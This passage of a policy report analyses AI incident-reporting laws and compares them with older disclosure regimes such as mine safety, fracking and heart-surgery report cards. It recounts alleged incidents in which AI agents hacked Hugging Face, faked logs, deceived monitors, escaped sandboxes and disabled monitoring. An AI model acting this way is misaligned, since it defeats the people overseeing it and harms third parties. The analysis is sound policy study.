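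Evidence that OpenAI arranged events to avoid a report would have to predate the breach. Examples would be a memo advising staff to label risky work as an evaluation, or a jump in the share of runs with that label after the law took effect in January 2026. A company could also delay the 15-day deadline, which starts when it discovers an incident, by not reading its logs. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI did any of this to avoid a report.

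### The same breach under other laws

Other states have borrowed heavily from California. KPMG's (2026) comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws describes catastrophic risk in California's terms, with the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds.

New York's legislature first passed a wider definition. It covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar definition, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

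The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* checks the breach against them and finds no duty to report it. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, no public evidence suggests a grave enough violation of fundamental rights, and harm to "property" seems to mean harm to physical objects. The European Commission has tried to close the gap through its guidelines, and the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list.

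| Law | What makes an event reportable | Would it have covered the breach? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | One of the four descriptions | Arguably, under the fourth | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California | Arguably, once in force | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Unrequested autonomous behaviour or failed controls, with evidence of higher risk | Probably | 72 hours |
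| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently much the same as California | Arguably, once in force | 72 hours or 15 days (accounts differ) |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted critical infrastructure, or violated fundamental rights | Probably not | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Probably, for companies that signed | Five days for cybersecurity breaches |

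The Illinois reporting deadline is uncertain because published summaries disagree. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives a 72-hour deadline and a January 2028 start date, while others give 15 days and a 2027 start.

New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but the shorter deadline makes no difference if an event isn't reportable. Both states could have received no report of the Hugging Face incident.

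*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a good argument for letting companies choose their own tests. But a fixed list of reportable events is also a prescriptive rule, and California's list was out of date within seven months of taking effect.

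### How the public found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until early August to file a confidential report, so the public learned more, and sooner, from voluntary disclosure than it would have from reporting under the law.

It worked less well when no victim had gone public first. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May and that the public learned of this from Reuters in September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's complaint also says OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

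OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigate the July breach. They produced the most detailed outside account, including the figure of about 700 attacking agents. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had responded.

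Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. This is selective disclosure, even though the authors were independent. Their findings may all be accurate, but readers can't tell whether managers ignored earlier warnings, because OpenAI had excluded that question.

California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that its agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of those incidents public. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

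No court has tested these claims. Not all of the 80 incidents were attacks, and some may have been trivial. But if the numbers are right, the public had heard about only a third of the incidents the company itself counted.

The lawsuit's legal basis also suggests that SB 53 was of little use here. The two main claims are unfair competition and public nuisance (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Lawyers have typically brought nuisance cases over products such as guns and opioids, so the state chose an untested argument rather than rely on its new reporting duty.

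### What companies have filed with California

The number of incident reports that developers have filed under SB 53 isn't public, and the emergency office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no frontier company's models had reached the law's reporting thresholds when it passed, so developers might have complied without filing any reports.

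If the 2027 summary gives a total of zero, California still won't know whether the models behaved well. The total would also be zero if they had escaped 80 times without injuring anyone.

Even a compulsory report could be very short. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could write, "On 9 July, a model in internal testing deceived our monitoring system in a way that increased catastrophic risk. We have contained the incident." The developer may amend the report when it learns more but isn't required to, so it would never have to tell the state what METR and Redwood found about the message board and the faked logs.

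### Threshold gaming in older regimes

Workplace safety offers better evidence of companies keeping events below a reporting threshold. US employers must log an injury if its treatment goes beyond first aid. The rules class a butterfly bandage as first aid and stitches as medical treatment, so an employer can keep some cuts out of the log by pressing the clinic to use the bandage. In a 2009 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to undertreat workers to hide or play down injuries.

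The survey doesn't show how many injuries went unrecorded this way. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the national survey based on employers' logs missed about 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses in Michigan. Some of the affected workers were self-employed, which put them outside the survey, and others never told their employer, so gaming probably explains only part of the gap.

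Medical device reports have a similar problem with categories. Manufacturers classify each report they send to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a death, an injury or a malfunction. Lalani and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021 that about 31,500 reports of patients' deaths were in a category other than death. Anyone who searched only the death reports would have missed these. The misclassification could reflect carelessness or honest doubt about the cause as well as gaming.

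Under its alternative summary reporting programme, the FDA also let some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic batches that didn't appear in its public database. In 2019, a Kaiser Health News investigation found that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database held fewer than 100 reports for 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000. The FDA then ended the programme and released more than five million old reports.

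These manufacturers had the FDA's permission, so their practice was closer to secret filing than to gaming the threshold. The FDA reasonably wanted to save its staff from reading thousands of nearly identical reports, but surgeons who checked the public record before choosing a stapler saw only about 1% of the known problems.

SB 53's injury requirement is hard to game because an AI developer can't easily disguise a death. The exception for evaluations looks easier to game, because the developer both designs the test and describes the behavior it was meant to elicit. If a legislature removes the injury requirement and keeps that exception, it should require developers to register the purpose of each test before running it.

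### Proposals for a lower threshold

In August, OpenAI became the first major lab to call for a stronger SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). It proposed monitoring for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. As published, the proposal doesn't mention reporting. If California used OpenAI's wording to define a reportable incident, the definition would cover the Hugging Face incident but leave out much of what OpenAI has since disclosed.

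The table compares it with a hypothetical broader rule that would require a developer to report whenever a model leaves its authorised environment or disables monitoring, even if nobody is harmed.

| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's wording | Broader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| A model escapes its sandbox and posts to GitHub, a code-sharing site (disclosed in July) | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
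| An agent escapes during training and contacts an outside chatbot (September) | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Internal agents disable monitoring (October) | Possibly | No, because no third party is involved | Yes |

In the September case, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. A state seeking early warning of weak controls would want this reported, even though nobody outside the company was harmed.

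CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. The resulting recommendations, which he released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the recommendations would also have independent testers give the state unredacted findings. The changes are not binding until the legislature acts, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting".

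A 48-hour deadline would help officials contain an ongoing incident, but the first report would often be wrong or nearly empty. OpenAI needed several days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own test, and the findings about faked logs took more than a month to appear. California would therefore need to require a fuller report later, instead of letting the developer decide whether to amend the first one.

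Aviation reporting goes further and covers near misses. US aircraft operators must notify investigators of events such as in-flight fires and flight-control failures, even when nobody is hurt. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot files within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and publishes many of them without names.

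An AI version could give engineers the same protection. It would suit small failures that an engineer might otherwise not report, but anonymity would be difficult because so few companies train frontier models. Voluntary reports also couldn't replace compulsory ones, since a company would still decide what the public heard. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have already proved insufficient.

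### The risk of too many reports

The main objection to a low threshold is that regulators would receive more trivial reports than they could handle. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Suspicious-activity reporting in finance illustrates the risk. US banks and other financial businesses, such as casinos and money-transfer firms, filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year. The economist Előd Takáts has argued that banks that fear punishment for missing a case will also report harmless transactions, which makes the important reports harder to find.

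Far fewer companies develop frontier AI. If OpenAI's 80 incidents all fell within one year, and five developers had similar records, California would receive about 400 reports a year, or eight a week, few enough for a small team to read every one.

Developers would file many more reports if the law covered every blocked attempt. A developer that ran ten million agent tasks a year, and whose monitors flagged one in a thousand, would have to file 10,000 reports. Most would describe an agent that tried a forbidden command and failed.

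California could require a separate report whenever a model gets past a control, and a monthly count of blocked attempts by type. This could ease the sorting problem raised in the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and others. The stapler case is a reason to publish the counts. If blocked attempts to disable monitoring rose from 20 a month to 2,000, outside researchers could ask why before an attempt succeeded.

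## Experiments and before-and-after studies of disclosure laws

If California published counts of blocked attempts, outsiders could ask better questions, but developers might not become more careful. Economists have tested in several older industries whether disclosure laws change companies' conduct. They usually compare companies that a new rule covers with similar companies that it doesn't, before and after the rule takes effect.

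Suppose that after a law took effect, annual accidents fell from 100 to 80 at the companies it covered and from 100 to 92 at those it didn't. Something other than the law, such as better equipment, probably prevented eight accidents in each group. The estimated effect of the law is the other 12 accidents prevented at the covered companies. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences.

Comparing covered and uncovered companies before and after a disclosure law assumes that, without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is wrong if the covered companies were already improving faster, or if something else happened to them in the same year. Legislatures often pass safety laws after a disaster, and the disaster may have frightened companies into taking more care. Recorded accidents may also fall because companies record fewer of the accidents they have. If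 uncovered companies improve too because they expect the law to cover them next, the comparison will understate the law's effect.

### Laws that changed conduct

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's overhaul of financial regulation. Mine owners registered with the SEC had to include their mines' safety records in annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the company had to file a separate notice within four business days. The mine-safety regulator already published these records on its website, so the law made almost no new information public.

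*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines owned by these companies with 23,533 other mines. After the law, safety citations per inspection hour fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. The study counted only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence, because employers would find those hard to omit from the record.

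It seems unlikely that public anger over the disaster explains the result by affecting well-known companies more than private ones. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010, and they had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that also followed a disaster and covered every mine. Greater leniency by inspectors also seems an unlikely explanation. If inspectors had become more lenient because serious citations would reach shareholders, they should have downgraded serious violations to minor ones, but minor citations, which companies didn't have to report, fell as well.

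Investors seem to have supplied some of the pressure. When the regulator only posted an imminent-danger order on its website, the owner's share price hardly moved. Once companies also had to file a notice, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% over the five trading days after the order. That result is statistically weak, but mutual funds also reduced their holdings in these companies, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investing. The extra safety reduced coal mines' output per hour worked by about 7%, a cost that Christensen and colleagues estimate at 0.9% of revenue.

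In 2013, Britain similarly made listed companies state their total greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. A public European register already listed the emissions of individual factories, which outside verifiers had checked. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used this register to compare 24 UK companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, without a significant change in their gross profit margins.

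Other estimates are higher. Downar and colleagues estimated a cut of 14–18% in a 2020 draft. Jouvenot and Krueger estimated about 16% in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (2019), using companies' voluntary figures and private estimates instead of the register. All the covered companies were British, so other events affecting British industry, such as the 2016 vote to leave the EU, could have influenced the result. A company can also lower its own emissions by buying electricity that it used to generate. The law probably reduced emissions at these factories, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

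The fracking rules provide a stronger test because states introduced them at different times, between 2010 and 2015, so a single national event can't easily explain the results. Operators had to disclose where each newly fractured well was, who ran it and which chemicals they pumped into it. In *Internalizing Externalities*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) studied 325,351 readings from rivers, lakes and streams in 16 states. They looked for four salts common in fracking wastewater and compared areas with fracking to nearby areas without it.

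Salt concentrations fell by 9–14% after the rules took effect, though the fall in bromide, one of the four salts, was generally not statistically significant. Areas that had only conventional drilling, which the rules didn't cover, showed no significant fall. Salt levels normally spike three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well brings up large amounts of wastewater. After the rules, that spike shrank by 22%, and spills became less likely.

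Operators improved something that the forms didn't ask about. The forms listed the chemicals going into the well, while most of the risk to rivers came from the wastewater coming out. Bonetti and colleagues argue that the rules worked by showing local people who was drilling and where. Press coverage, protests and volunteering with anti-fracking groups all increased after the rules began, and the water improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group. (Those counties may differ in other ways, so this part of the evidence is weaker.)

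Every state let operators apply to withhold the names of chemicals as trade secrets. The disclosure rules seem to have worked anyway, perhaps because the operator, place and date stayed public. Electrek used similar fields to identify fatal Tesla crashes despite the redactions. If a regulator has to allow some secrecy, it should keep public the fields that let outsiders identify an event.

### Laws that companies gamed or met with "we don't know"

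New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart-bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, the year Pennsylvania started publishing both. Surgeons could improve their rates by operating better or by avoiding patients who were likely to die. In an invented example, a hospital turns away half its high-risk patients. Surgery kills 1% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients, and 20% of high-risk patients die without surgery.

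| | Operates on everyone | Turns away half the high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk operations | 900 | 900 |
| High-risk operations | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths after surgery | 19 | 14 |
| Death rate after surgery | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Deaths among patients turned away | 0 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 19 | 24 |

The hospital's record improves even though five more people die. Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that aren't in the data.

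*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994, using hospital use in the previous year to measure how ill they were. Bypass patients in the two states became about 4–5% less ill relative to those elsewhere. Heart-attack patients, whom hospitals have little choice about admitting, did not. The change therefore probably came from surgeons choosing healthier patients. In an earlier survey that the study cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they had done this because of the report cards.

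The report cards also did some good, because severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that, overall, costs rose and health got worse, particularly for the sickest patients. Several earlier studies had found dramatic improvements in New York, but they looked only at patients who received surgery, so they missed anyone a surgeon had turned away. The data used by Dranove and colleagues end in 1994, and hospitals may have improved their care later.

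An AI developer could game a safety score by choosing an easier version of a test, without turning anyone away. In OpenAI's virology result, the multiple-choice format hid an improvement in the model, which shows how much the choice of test can matter, even if the company wasn't trying to game the score.

The Dodd-Frank Act also contained a much less successful disclosure rule. Companies whose products need tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold must investigate whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining. Many companies report that they can't find out.

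| Filings covering | Companies unable to determine the origin |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 67% of a sample, according to a trade-press report |
| 2022 | 53% of those that investigated further |
| 2023 | 62% of those that investigated further |

The first figure comes from an FDAnews report on an early review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the second from GAO's *Conflict Minerals*, and the third from a later GAO review. The 2013 figure may have a different base, so the table doesn't show a precise trend, but it shows no steady improvement over a decade.

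The number of companies filing also fell, from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, before rising in 2023, according to Kavanagh in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. A company faces no penalty if it finds that its purchases supported armed groups, as long as it reports this. It can also comply by describing a search that found nothing. Such a report may be honest, because smelters mix ore from many mines, but it gives a buyer very little information.

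GAO's counts have no comparison group, so they can't show what companies would have known without the law. In 2017, Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim compared mining areas in Congo that the law affected to different degrees. They found that it had increased the looting of civilians and shifted fighting between militias towards gold-mining areas. A disclosure law can therefore affect people far from a company's headquarters even when the company's filings are uninformative.

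Supply-chain laws often rely on shoppers to reward careful companies. In *The Limitations of Supply Chain Disclosure Regimes*, Chilton and Sarfaty (2017) used survey experiments to examine whether consumers can tell good supply-chain disclosures from poor ones, and they are pessimistic about such laws. Experiments suit this question because researchers can randomly assign disclosures to readers. If people rate a company that inspects its factories no higher than one that only has a policy, the reason can't be that different kinds of people chose to read each statement.

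Survey participants are asked to read the text, which few shoppers would do. But a disclosure law may still work if newspapers or campaign groups read the filings for shoppers, as local groups did with fracking. We know less about whether this happens with supply chains. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, notes that few empirical studies have examined whether these disclosures put any pressure on companies.

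### Four features that separate the cases

The five laws differ in whether they had:

- a countable outcome
- a source of data independent of the company
- a reader able to act on the information
- figures that are comparable between companies

| Law | Countable outcome | Independent source | Reader able to act | Comparable between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Citations and injuries | Inspectors, for citations | Investors | Yes, as rates |
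| UK emissions | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Outside verifiers | Probably investors and customers | Yes, especially relative to sales |
| Fracking | Salt in rivers | Public water monitoring | Local press and campaigners | Forms yes, pollution no |
| Heart surgery | Deaths | State health agencies | Patients and referring doctors | Only partly, because patients differ |
| Conflict minerals | None in most filings | Rarely | Few | Poorly |

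The heart-surgery report cards had three of the features and still did harm. Surgeons cared about their published rates, and because the rates were poorly comparable, they could improve them by operating on healthier patients. A law that puts heavy pressure on people to improve a misleading number can be worse than a law whose disclosures nobody reads.

With fracking, outsiders usually couldn't tell which company had polluted a river, but the public knew which companies were drilling nearby and could press all of them to be careful. So the comparability of disclosures matters most when readers reward or punish companies based on a score.

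Independent sources can also be influenced. Christensen and colleagues cite a restaurant study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie that found hygiene inspectors became more likely to award marks just above a grade boundary once grades went on public display. Inspectors may hesitate to give a low mark if they know it will hurt a business.

Five laws are too few to prove that these features make disclosure work. Researchers also need a countable outcome and reliable data to study a law, so they may overlook successful laws that lack them. Modern-slavery statements, for example, might change how some buyers treat their suppliers without producing data that economists could use.

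### AI disclosure laws

Researchers don't seem to have done a before-and-after study yet of whether an AI disclosure law changed companies' conduct. Studies of New York City's bias audits count what employers posted and check its quality, but they don't measure whether hiring became fairer.

| Disclosure | Countable outcome | Independent source | Reader able to act | Comparable between companies |
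|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier frameworks | Not for catastrophes; control failures are countable | Little so far | The state, within limits | Poorly, since developers choose their own tests |
| Bias audits | Impact ratios | Partly; auditors often rely on employers' or vendors' data | Lawyers and regulators more than applicants | Poorly, because of pooling and missing data |
| Crash reports | Crashes and injuries | Police and news reports, for serious crashes | The regulator, which can seek a recall | Poorly without mileage |

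Crash reports most resemble the mine-safety records, but they lack mileage. Bias audits could repeat the surgery problem, even though their numbers make them look strong. If applicants or courts began to rely on the ratios, employers could use pooled data to improve their ratios without treating anyone differently.

Frontier frameworks are the hardest of the three to study. In a hypothetical study of five covered developers and five similar uncovered ones, each group might have 20 loss-of-control incidents a year. If California's law reduced incidents by the same proportion as the mine-safety rule reduced citations, it would prevent about two a year. Chance alone would typically move a before-and-after comparison of the two groups by about nine incidents, so the law's effect would be undetectable. There is also no obvious comparison group, because the leading American developers are all covered.

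The incident count would also be hard to interpret. If a developer reported 80 escapes one year and 120 the next, its safeguards might have become worse, or it might have run more agents or monitored them better. Researchers would need the number of agent runs and a fixed set of outside tests, much as the mine study needed hours worked and inspection hours.

They would also need figures from before the law. The US has made factories report their toxic emissions since the late 1980s, but Bonetti and colleagues note that studies of that programme lack emissions data from before it began, and economists still argue about its effect. For California's law, outsiders could establish part of a baseline by testing older models, if they can still run them, but the only records of a developer's past control failures may be in its own logs.

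Hiring laws are better suited to such studies because they cover many more companies. Researchers could take employers that recruit both in New York City and elsewhere, and compare how often each group of applicants got interviews in the two places before and after enforcement began in July 2023. The effect would look too small if employers changed their software nationwide, but would be easier to see if they stopped using the software only for New York jobs, as one employer told Wright and colleagues it had. The main obstacle is getting hiring records from before 2023, which employers and software vendors have little reason to share.

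New York City's enforcement department could also run an experiment. It could randomly choose half the large employers on a list, require them to state whether they use scoring software, and compare audits and hiring in the two halves a year later. Random selection would make it unlikely that earlier differences in the employers' behavior explained the result.

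## Interviews, inquiries and field studies of safety paperwork

An experiment on New York employers could show whether a disclosure duty changed hiring, but not what it changed inside the companies. A useful internal process can produce a bland public document. Suppose a developer's release report says only, "We assessed the risks of file access and adopted appropriate safeguards." Before writing that sentence, a manager may have asked an engineer whether the new agent could delete a customer's files, learned that it could, and removed the permission. The duty to write the sentence would then have made the product safer, even though the sentence gives readers no information.

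A duty to write could improve decisions in at least four ways:

- The company has to assign somebody to the subject.
- That person has to get answers before the launch.
- Staff who object leave a record that others can find later.
- A manager who has to sign the document has a reason to read it.

A company can defeat all four by assigning the work to a junior employee, collecting the answers after the launch, discouraging written objections and giving the manager only the signature page.

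### Two assessments of one technology

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before they buy or build a system that holds personal information. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compared how two departments carried out these assessments for radio chips readable from a distance.

The State Department planned to put radio chips in passports to hold the owner's personal details and photograph. Its assessment filled about a page and a half and didn't mention the chips or any privacy risk they might create. The Department of Homeland Security planned to put similar chips, holding only a reference number, in the forms that foreign visitors carry. Its two assessments ran to 8 and 33 pages and included charts of each threat and the safeguard against it.

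Internal documents that came out later show that State Department officials were discussing "skimming", in which a stranger reads the passport's chip without the owner's knowledge, as early as January 2003. They didn't order tests until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. Critics attacked the department's proposed rule, and the final version added shielding in the passport cover, a locking code and encryption. Public criticism seems to have led to these changes, which came a year late and should have come from the assessment.

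Bamberger and Mulligan give three reasons for the difference. Homeland Security had a chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who reported directly to the secretary and kept the department and the White House from editing her assessments. She placed privacy specialists inside the programmes they were assessing. She also helped set up a committee of outside experts to whom officials had to explain their decisions. At State, an assistant secretary with many other duties was formally responsible for privacy, and that post later stood empty for more than a year.

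Kelly's arrangements were fragile. After she resigned, her job was vacant for ten months, and her successor had less experience and pushed less hard. In the government's figures for 2006, Homeland Security lacked compliant assessments for 76% of the systems that needed them. State reported complete or current assessments for 151% of its systems, which shows that such counts can be unreliable.

This comparison covers only two projects, and Kelly was one of the people the researchers interviewed, but the pattern extended beyond those projects. In Senate testimony, the advocacy group CDT (2008) described most of State's assessments as one or two pages long and Homeland Security's as 25 to 35. The evidence that the longer assessments led to better decisions is weaker. Homeland Security abandoned its visitor chips in 2007 because the chips couldn't establish that the person leaving was the person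 who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessment process helped to expose this flaw, but government auditors had reported it a month earlier.

Bamberger and Mulligan then turned to companies, interviewing chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*. The officers described trying to meet customers' expectations as well as the letter of the law, partly because they feared regulators, campaigners and the press. The researchers told the privacy scholar Solove, on his blog, that for a later book they extended the interviews to Germany, France, Spain and the UK, and also spoke to engineers and regulators. Admired members of a profession are likely to describe it flatteringly, so these interviews are better evidence of what a strong privacy office can do than of what a typical one does.

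### Pollution plans that stayed at the factory

The best statistical evidence that compulsory planning works comes from factories. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) uses the term in its title for rules that require managers to assess risks and write plans but don't specify which technology to use or what result to achieve. SB 53 is largely a rule of this kind.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 states with pollution-prevention rules that required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set goals and procedures for reducing them. Using records from just over 31,000 plants, she found that reported toxic releases fell by about 30% at the covered plants relative to plants elsewhere. Covered plants were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by replacing a toxic solvent instead of filtering it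 out afterwards.

She could detect the effect for only about six years after a state adopted its programme. The plants may have run out of cheap improvements by then, or their managers may have begun to copy the previous year's plan. If the plants ran out of improvements, planning would stay useful for AI developers, because a new model would bring new improvements to make. If managers lost interest, an annual framework review could also become a formality while the models grow more dangerous.

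In at least two of the states, Massachusetts and New Jersey, plants kept the full plan and gave the state a summary, so public reaction to the plans can't explain much of the improvement there. But plants in every state also had to publish their yearly releases, which gave managers a public number to improve. The evidence therefore supports combining private planning with published results, but doesn't show what private planning would do alone.

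The main weakness is that the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. States that chose these programmes may also have differed from the others in ways the data don't capture.

### When having to explain a decision improves it

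Psychologists have run laboratory tests of the second route, answering questions before a launch. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments in which people had to justify their judgments to others. This sometimes reduced their biases, sometimes had no effect, and sometimes made the biases worse.

The effect of accountability depended largely on timing and audience. People thought more self-critically if they learned before forming an opinion that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. If they had already committed to an opinion, they mostly looked for arguments to defend it. If they knew what the audience wanted to hear, they tended to shift their opinion towards it. Staff writing a safety report lack these conditions for self-critical thinking if they begin after the company has announced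 a launch date, or if the regulator who will read it plainly hopes for reassurance.

An organisation can hold people accountable for the outcomes of their decisions or for the process they used to make them. Outcomes are a poor way to judge decisions that risk rare disasters. If a careless release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the manager who approves it will look right 99 times out of 100. Safety documents are therefore mostly a form of process accountability, used to check whether the reasoning was sound.

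Early experiments favoured process accountability, which means judging people on their reasoning rather than their results, but later ones showed its limits. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability improved judgment on simple tasks, where people could weigh each clue separately. It had no such advantage on complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Judging a frontier model looks more like a complex task, since skill at hacking, for instance, is more dangerous in a model that can also disable its monitoring. In a forecasting tournament, people judged on both reasoning and results were more accurate than those judged on reasoning alone, so developers might do better if they also recorded predictions that somebody could score later.

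Professionals can react differently from laboratory volunteers. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountability sometimes led staff from several advertising agencies to stress information that the people they answered to would find acceptable over the most accurate information. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, also warn that the experiments do not capture some aspects of working relationships. Given this mixed record, a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis recommends that agencies test new accountability rules in controlled field trials before relying on them, but legislators working on AI have run no such trials.

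### Privacy offices that tick boxes

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, describes companies where none of the four routes seems to have worked well. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff, lawyers and compliance software vendors, and attended the industry's conferences. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Another former engineer thought the privacy team didn't want to get in the way of creative work.

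Several lawyers told Waldman that companies' risk programmes often measured the risk to the company. Such a programme can keep its name while doing little to protect users. Suppose an app stores its users' locations for five years. A team considering the risk to users may realise that a stalker could exploit the data and decide to keep it for only a month, whereas a team considering the risk of a fine may add a consent button and keep everything.

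Outside assessment didn't necessarily help. After a privacy case, the Federal Trade Commission required Google to get regular assessments from an independent firm. Waldman read the redacted version of the first assessment and found that the evidence for the quality of Google's privacy programme was largely Google's own statements.

Waldman's interviews can't show how common any of this is, and he acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard for users. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), the privacy lawyer Al Gidari said it would be "a false conclusion" to say that assessments aren't working. But Waldman later wrote a book based on many more interviews, which, according to a review in Jotwell, similarly found that companies limited the influence of well-meaning privacy staff and turned their work towards collecting more data.

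Waldman's account and Bamberger and Mulligan's are easier to reconcile than they look, because Waldman relied heavily on engineers, and Bamberger and Mulligan on the heads of privacy offices. A privacy officer can sincerely see herself as a steward of customers' data while an engineer three levels down treats her form as an obstacle, which is how people inside a company experience decoupling.

### The Nimrod safety case

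A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases, and some AI developers now promise them. Britain's Ministry of Defence had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

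The government commissioned an inquiry, and *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) appeared three years later. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the safety case with a team from the ministry, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The safety case missed the fire risk that destroyed the aircraft, although the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

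Haddon-Cave blamed an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which gave people who believed it no reason to search hard for dangers. BAE left open more than 40% of the hazards it had identified and left about another 30% unclassified, but the ministry accepted the task as complete. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports his criticism that the ministry had "outsourced its thinking" along with the paperwork.

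The Nimrod safety case had writers assigned to it, questions to answer, an independent adviser and formal acceptance by the customer. A legislature that copied those features into an AI law could get the same result. Frontier developers risk making the same assumption that their systems are safe anyway, since each model a company releases without disaster makes the next one seem safe.

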